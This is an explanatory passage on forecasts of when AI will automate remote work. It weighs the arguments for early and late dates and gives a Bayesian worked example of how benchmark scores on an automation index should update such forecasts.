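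Fewer companies have cut jobs because of AI than expected to. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents to a global survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14 per cent reported a reduction a year later, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. In 2026, 39 per cent expected cuts over the following year. If reported cuts fall short of expectations by the same proportion, about 17 per cent will report cuts in 2027.

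### The case for an early date and the case for a late one

People who expect automation soon can point to the speed of the rise, from 38 completed projects to 99 in about four months.

They can also argue that the effects will come in bursts. As models improve, people will be able to hand over more tasks to them, and Hong and colleagues expect the economic impact to grow a lot when that happens. If models are now almost good enough for many tasks, one new model could make it possible to hand over several at once.

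Progress could also speed up if AI takes over AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the AI Digest survey as a way to track roughly this view of the future, in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities. Someone who holds that view has a reason to think that curves fitted to past scores underestimate future progress. But none of the suites covered here measures this effect well, so it needs separate evidence.

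People who think automation is far off can accept every score on the index. They mainly argue that self-contained projects are only part of a job, and that nobody has shown AI doing the rest for months at a time. Brand and Burnham, who hold this view, expected the index to take longer to saturate than GDPval or APEX-Agents.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, or around 2045, and noted that most people would consider even this aggressive. At the time, Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two to three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought transformative AI could be more than 100 years away. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* has since charted the changing predictions of 15 people and groups, including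 Erdil and Amodei, on a scale from 2026 to 2046.

Such large disagreements are possible because the date of automation depends on much more than capability. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists four other factors: how fast AI spreads through the economy, how well it can substitute for workers, how firms and workers adapt, and how much AI costs. The index measures capability far better than any of these.

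The case for early automation now relies heavily on one model's score, and developers may have trained that model on similar projects. The case for later automation can become impossible to test if its supporters dismiss every test once AI scores near the maximum. They should be able to name a result that would make them expect automation sooner, such as an AI handling a stream of projects for real clients over several months, including the clients' questions and complaints.

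### How much should a score change someone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to answer this. A person starts with some odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of the evidence if the claim is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose that before October 2025, someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI would be able to fill most remote jobs by the end of 2030. The table shows how three results might change that estimate. All the chances are invented, and those in each row are conditional on the earlier results. The last result hasn't happened yet.

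| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score of 2.5% in October 2025 | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 17% |
| Rise to about 40% by November 2026 | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 41% |
| Score of 90% by the end of 2027 | 80% | 35% | 2.3 | 62% |

For the first row, the odds of 0.25 become 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21, a probability of about 17 per cent. The low score barely lowers the odds because AI could easily have failed nearly all of these projects in 2025 even if it were going to be able to fill most remote jobs in 2030.

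The fast rise is stronger evidence than saturation, because the rise would be more surprising if remote jobs were safe for a long time. Saturation would raise the estimate again, but by less, because the rise had already made saturation more likely. If the score were still below 90 per cent at the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio with these numbers would be 0.31 (0.20/0.65), and the estimate would fall back to about 18 per cent.

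Someone who thinks the tests have little to do with jobs would use ratios closer to 1. With 1.5 for the rise and 1.2 for saturation, the final estimate would be 27 per cent instead of 62. This person would agree with someone who reached 62 per cent on every score and on the starting point, and would disagree only about how likely those scores were if AI can't fill most remote jobs by 2030.

The AI Digest survey offers a little evidence for the smaller ratios. If people with early dates and people with late dates predicted the 2025 benchmark results about equally well, they may have expected similar scores, and results that both groups expected can't show which group is right. But most of those results came from other benchmarks, and probably few people in either group expected 41.3 per cent on the index by November 2026.

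The ratio also depends on the claim. The recent rise in the score is strong evidence that an AI will complete more than half of the index's projects by the end of 2027. If the rise was 12 times as likely if that claim is true as if it is false, someone who gave the claim a 50 per cent chance before the rise should now give it 92 per cent. The ratio should be closer to 1 for the claim that employers will have replaced most remote workers by 2030, because adoption could be slow whatever the score.

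Doubts about the score itself also weaken the evidence. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that lenient evaluation or an unusually large budget would have produced a score of about 40 per cent whether or not the claim about remote jobs was true. The ratio for the rise would then drop from 3.3 to 2.3, and the estimate after the rise would drop from 41 to 33 per cent.

It would also be a mistake to multiply the odds by a separate ratio for every suite on which Fable 5.2 does well, because much of the improvement probably has the same cause, such as better training for long tasks. If one cause raised three scores and each had a ratio of 2, treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 8, when the right figure might not be much more than 2.
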